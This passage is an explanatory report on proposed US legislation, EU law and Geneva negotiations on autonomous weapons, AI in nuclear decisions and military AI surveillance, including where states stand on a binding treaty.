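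S. 4697, one of the Senate bills, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention. The usual wording is "select and engage". Because the bill uses "or", a drone whose camera labels tanks for an operator to choose from might count as autonomous, and so would many weapons already in service.

### The defence act for fiscal 2027

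The Coons-Reed bill has come closest to becoming law. Its sponsors linked it to the Department's attempts to "blacklist" AI companies over safeguards (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026). In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee, which then had a Republican majority, put most of the bill into its draft of the defence act. The committee also took substantial parts of Kelly's bill, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) credits Kelly with the draft's phrase about "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force.

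The draft supports military AI more than the sponsors' announcement suggests. It urges the Department to "maximize" its use of AI and autonomy, and it largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons. It would ban lethal force only when used "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, 2026). If the Department decides what is appropriate, the ban would cover only uses it already considers wrong.

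Liang reports more detailed requirements that give the phrase some content. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or stop them, have fail-safe mechanisms that return them to manual control, and record how they selected their targets. A jammed drone could have difficulty meeting these requirements because its operator cannot supervise it after losing the radio link. The Department's lawyers would have to argue that aborting when the drone loses its target is enough of a fail-safe. The records would help an investigator learn whether a person or the software chose to target a truck.

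The original bill calls for manual override only until AI systems are about as reliable as crewed ones (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, 2026). This resembles Amodei's reliability argument but adds an end point. Applying this standard requires measuring how often human crews attack the wrong target, and that rate will differ between a clear day at sea and a crowded street. The bill assigns the testing to the Department's independent testing office. Liang notes that the Department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

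On surveillance, the Coons-Reed bill would ban the Department from using AI for "warrantless monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people reasonably believed to be in the United States. In the case of the million phones in a port city, the Department would be profiling people in the United States without a warrant, so the ban seems to apply whether the profiling is "mass" or "deliberate". The bill would protect a foreign student in Ohio but not an American living in Paris. A government lawyer might still argue that "warrantless" refers only to searches that need a warrant, and that buying data doesn't need one. Liang considers the committee's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals.

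The final wording would determine whether anyone could waive these rules. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute, but the committee draft would write into law the directive's review process, which now lets the Deputy Secretary waive review in urgent cases. The sponsors' summary of the Coons-Reed bill lists no waiver. If Congress copied the directive's waiver without a time limit or a duty to report its use, the Department could skip senior review much as it can today.

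The House version leaves more to the Department, requiring it to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. A later Secretary could still change the resulting policy. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes another provision, a programme for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses across the Department. The Senate draft has a similar repository that would include near misses. Either might have recorded earlier cases in which a database listed a civilian building as military.

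The House narrowly passed its version on 22 July. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July for reasons unrelated to AI. The Democratic leader objected to the war with Iran and the size of the budget. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a joint text in late November. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), both versions expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes a final act by then.

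Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than six decades, so a lapse would be unusual. A lapse might help those who want stricter limits, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed, who wrote much of the Senate text, is in line to chair the committee that would draft a new bill. They would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

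The Coons-Reed bill would not settle the dispute over contracts that prompted it. The sponsors' summary contains no rule on when the Department may exclude a supplier for keeping an exception. But the bill would make the dispute less important, because Anthropic would have less reason to insist on a surveillance exception if a statute already contained one.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the one use for which Congress already has a rule in force. The defence act for fiscal 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a presidential decision to use these weapons. The rule applies to the executive branch, and no official can repeal it. But it is a statement of policy with no penalty or enforcement procedure, so it is closer to guidance than to a binding limit.

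The Senate draft would add a flat prohibition on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft's prohibition would not cover the information used to make the decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning might rely on a model's estimate that the missiles were real and on a model's ranking of targets. The president would still make the decision, but in much the same way as the officer in the example of the phone call at the depot.

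Gillibrand's bill would extend human control to nuclear targeting, but the committee left that part out of the draft. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Department also went further than the draft by promising to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing" as well as executing the president's decision. That promise is policy, so an administration can change it in its next review.

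In November 2024 President Xi Jinping of China and President Joe Biden affirmed the narrower principle that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not agree to inspections, and neither country can easily check what software the other has put in its command system.

### The military exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The European Union has the most extensive law on AI, but the law does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Member states excluded these uses because the EU's treaties leave national security to them, and the law's preamble says that international law is the more suitable framework for military AI.

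The EU's rules can apply to some uses of a general-purpose model and not to others. If a French company sells the same model to banks and to the army, the rules cover the sale to the banks. The army may also learn something about the model from the documentation and testing that the rules require. But if a French officer uses the model to rank targets, French policy, the contract and the law of war set the limits on that use.

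### The two-tier proposal in Geneva

Most proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons have two tiers, banning some weapons and regulating the others. The Red Cross position described earlier has this form, as does the position of the campaign Stop Killer Robots. The campaign would ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

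That version bans a drone that targets human body heat, and a weapon that changes its own target list in the field, since its commander cannot know what it will attack. A loitering munition that strikes only one type of military radar could remain lawful if its commander limits the area and time of its use.

The two tiers make agreement easier because states can keep their missile defences. They also shift the dispute to which weapons belong in each tier. A government that wants few restrictions can support a ban but define the banned class so narrowly that it covers no existing weapon.

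Government experts have negotiated for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Drafts from 2025 covered weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, and limited the targets, duration and area for any such weapons that states could keep. In September 2026 the experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding, which makes it easier for diplomats to agree on firm wording.

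The review conference in November was supposed to decide the next step. Khaama Press reports that seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The parties instead agreed on the two-year mandate for experts. The UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding text was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). However, a single state will still be able to block a treaty in 2028.

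Delegates spent much of the time on procedure. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal meetings. The talks ended after four in the morning with delegates arguing over a few words. A diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result disappointing but said it "could have been much worse".

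### What the states want

**United States.** The American delegation in Geneva opposes binding rules, for the reasons described earlier, and did so before the present administration. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but under Trump it voted against the one in 2025.

Russia says existing law is enough, and has voted against the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. It uses drones with on-board guidance in Ukraine, so new rules would restrict weapons it relies on now.

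China supports a ban on autonomous weapons but defines the banned class very narrowly. In a 2022 paper, it listed five basic characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon: it is lethal, it works without human intervention throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, its effects are indiscriminate, and it can learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, any weapon with an off switch would fall outside the ban. China abstained on the 2023 resolution.

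India prefers to keep the subject within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where every party has a veto, and considers a binding treaty premature. It was one of five states that voted against the 2023 resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament.

Ukraine may be among the roughly 100 countries that want binding rules. It supported a protocol or was at least open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine's forces depend on drones that finish their attacks without a radio link, so its position suggests that a country at war may accept limits if they leave room for weapons whose targets a person has chosen. However, Ukraine may also expect Russia to block the text.

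Support in the First Committee has been steady. The resolution on autonomous weapons received 164 votes in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. In October 2026, by the Red Cross's count, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument. These resolutions are not binding, and governments risk little by voting for them in New York. The gap between 163 states there and about 100 in Geneva is partly due to the convention's smaller membership.

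InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a process outside the convention, so that no single state has a veto. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties gave members a clear rule and made the weapons less acceptable elsewhere, but the United States, Russia, China and India joined neither. Five of Russia's European neighbours have since left the landmine treaty because they fear an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also lose members if it banned something they thought they needed at the front.

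### Whether any international text reaches decision support

A treaty based on the Geneva drafts would probably not cover target lists that an officer approves. Rosen points out that armed forces already use decision support and target generation in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and that neither law nor policy has dealt properly with the harm to civilians.

Non-binding texts have a broader scope. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed, covers military AI in general, including decision support. Endorsing states agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, that staff should understand the limits of their systems, and that each system should have "explicit, well-defined uses". The last of these is as hard to apply to a general-purpose model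 as the Department's ethical principle with the same wording. Nobody can enforce the declaration, and each government judges its own compliance.

The first version of the declaration, in February 2023, called for states to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons. The final version, in November, omitted this limit, which was the most specific in the first. The omission probably made it easier for some governments to sign.

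The General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI in December 2024, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. It asked states for their views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. Those uses could include intelligence summaries and target lists. This is a modest step, but it puts them on the UN's agenda, which the Geneva talks do not do.

A series of summits on responsible military AI also covers the whole range. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, states could sign a list of principles on human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed. The United States and China did not sign. The summit took place three weeks before the Department's deadline for Anthropic.
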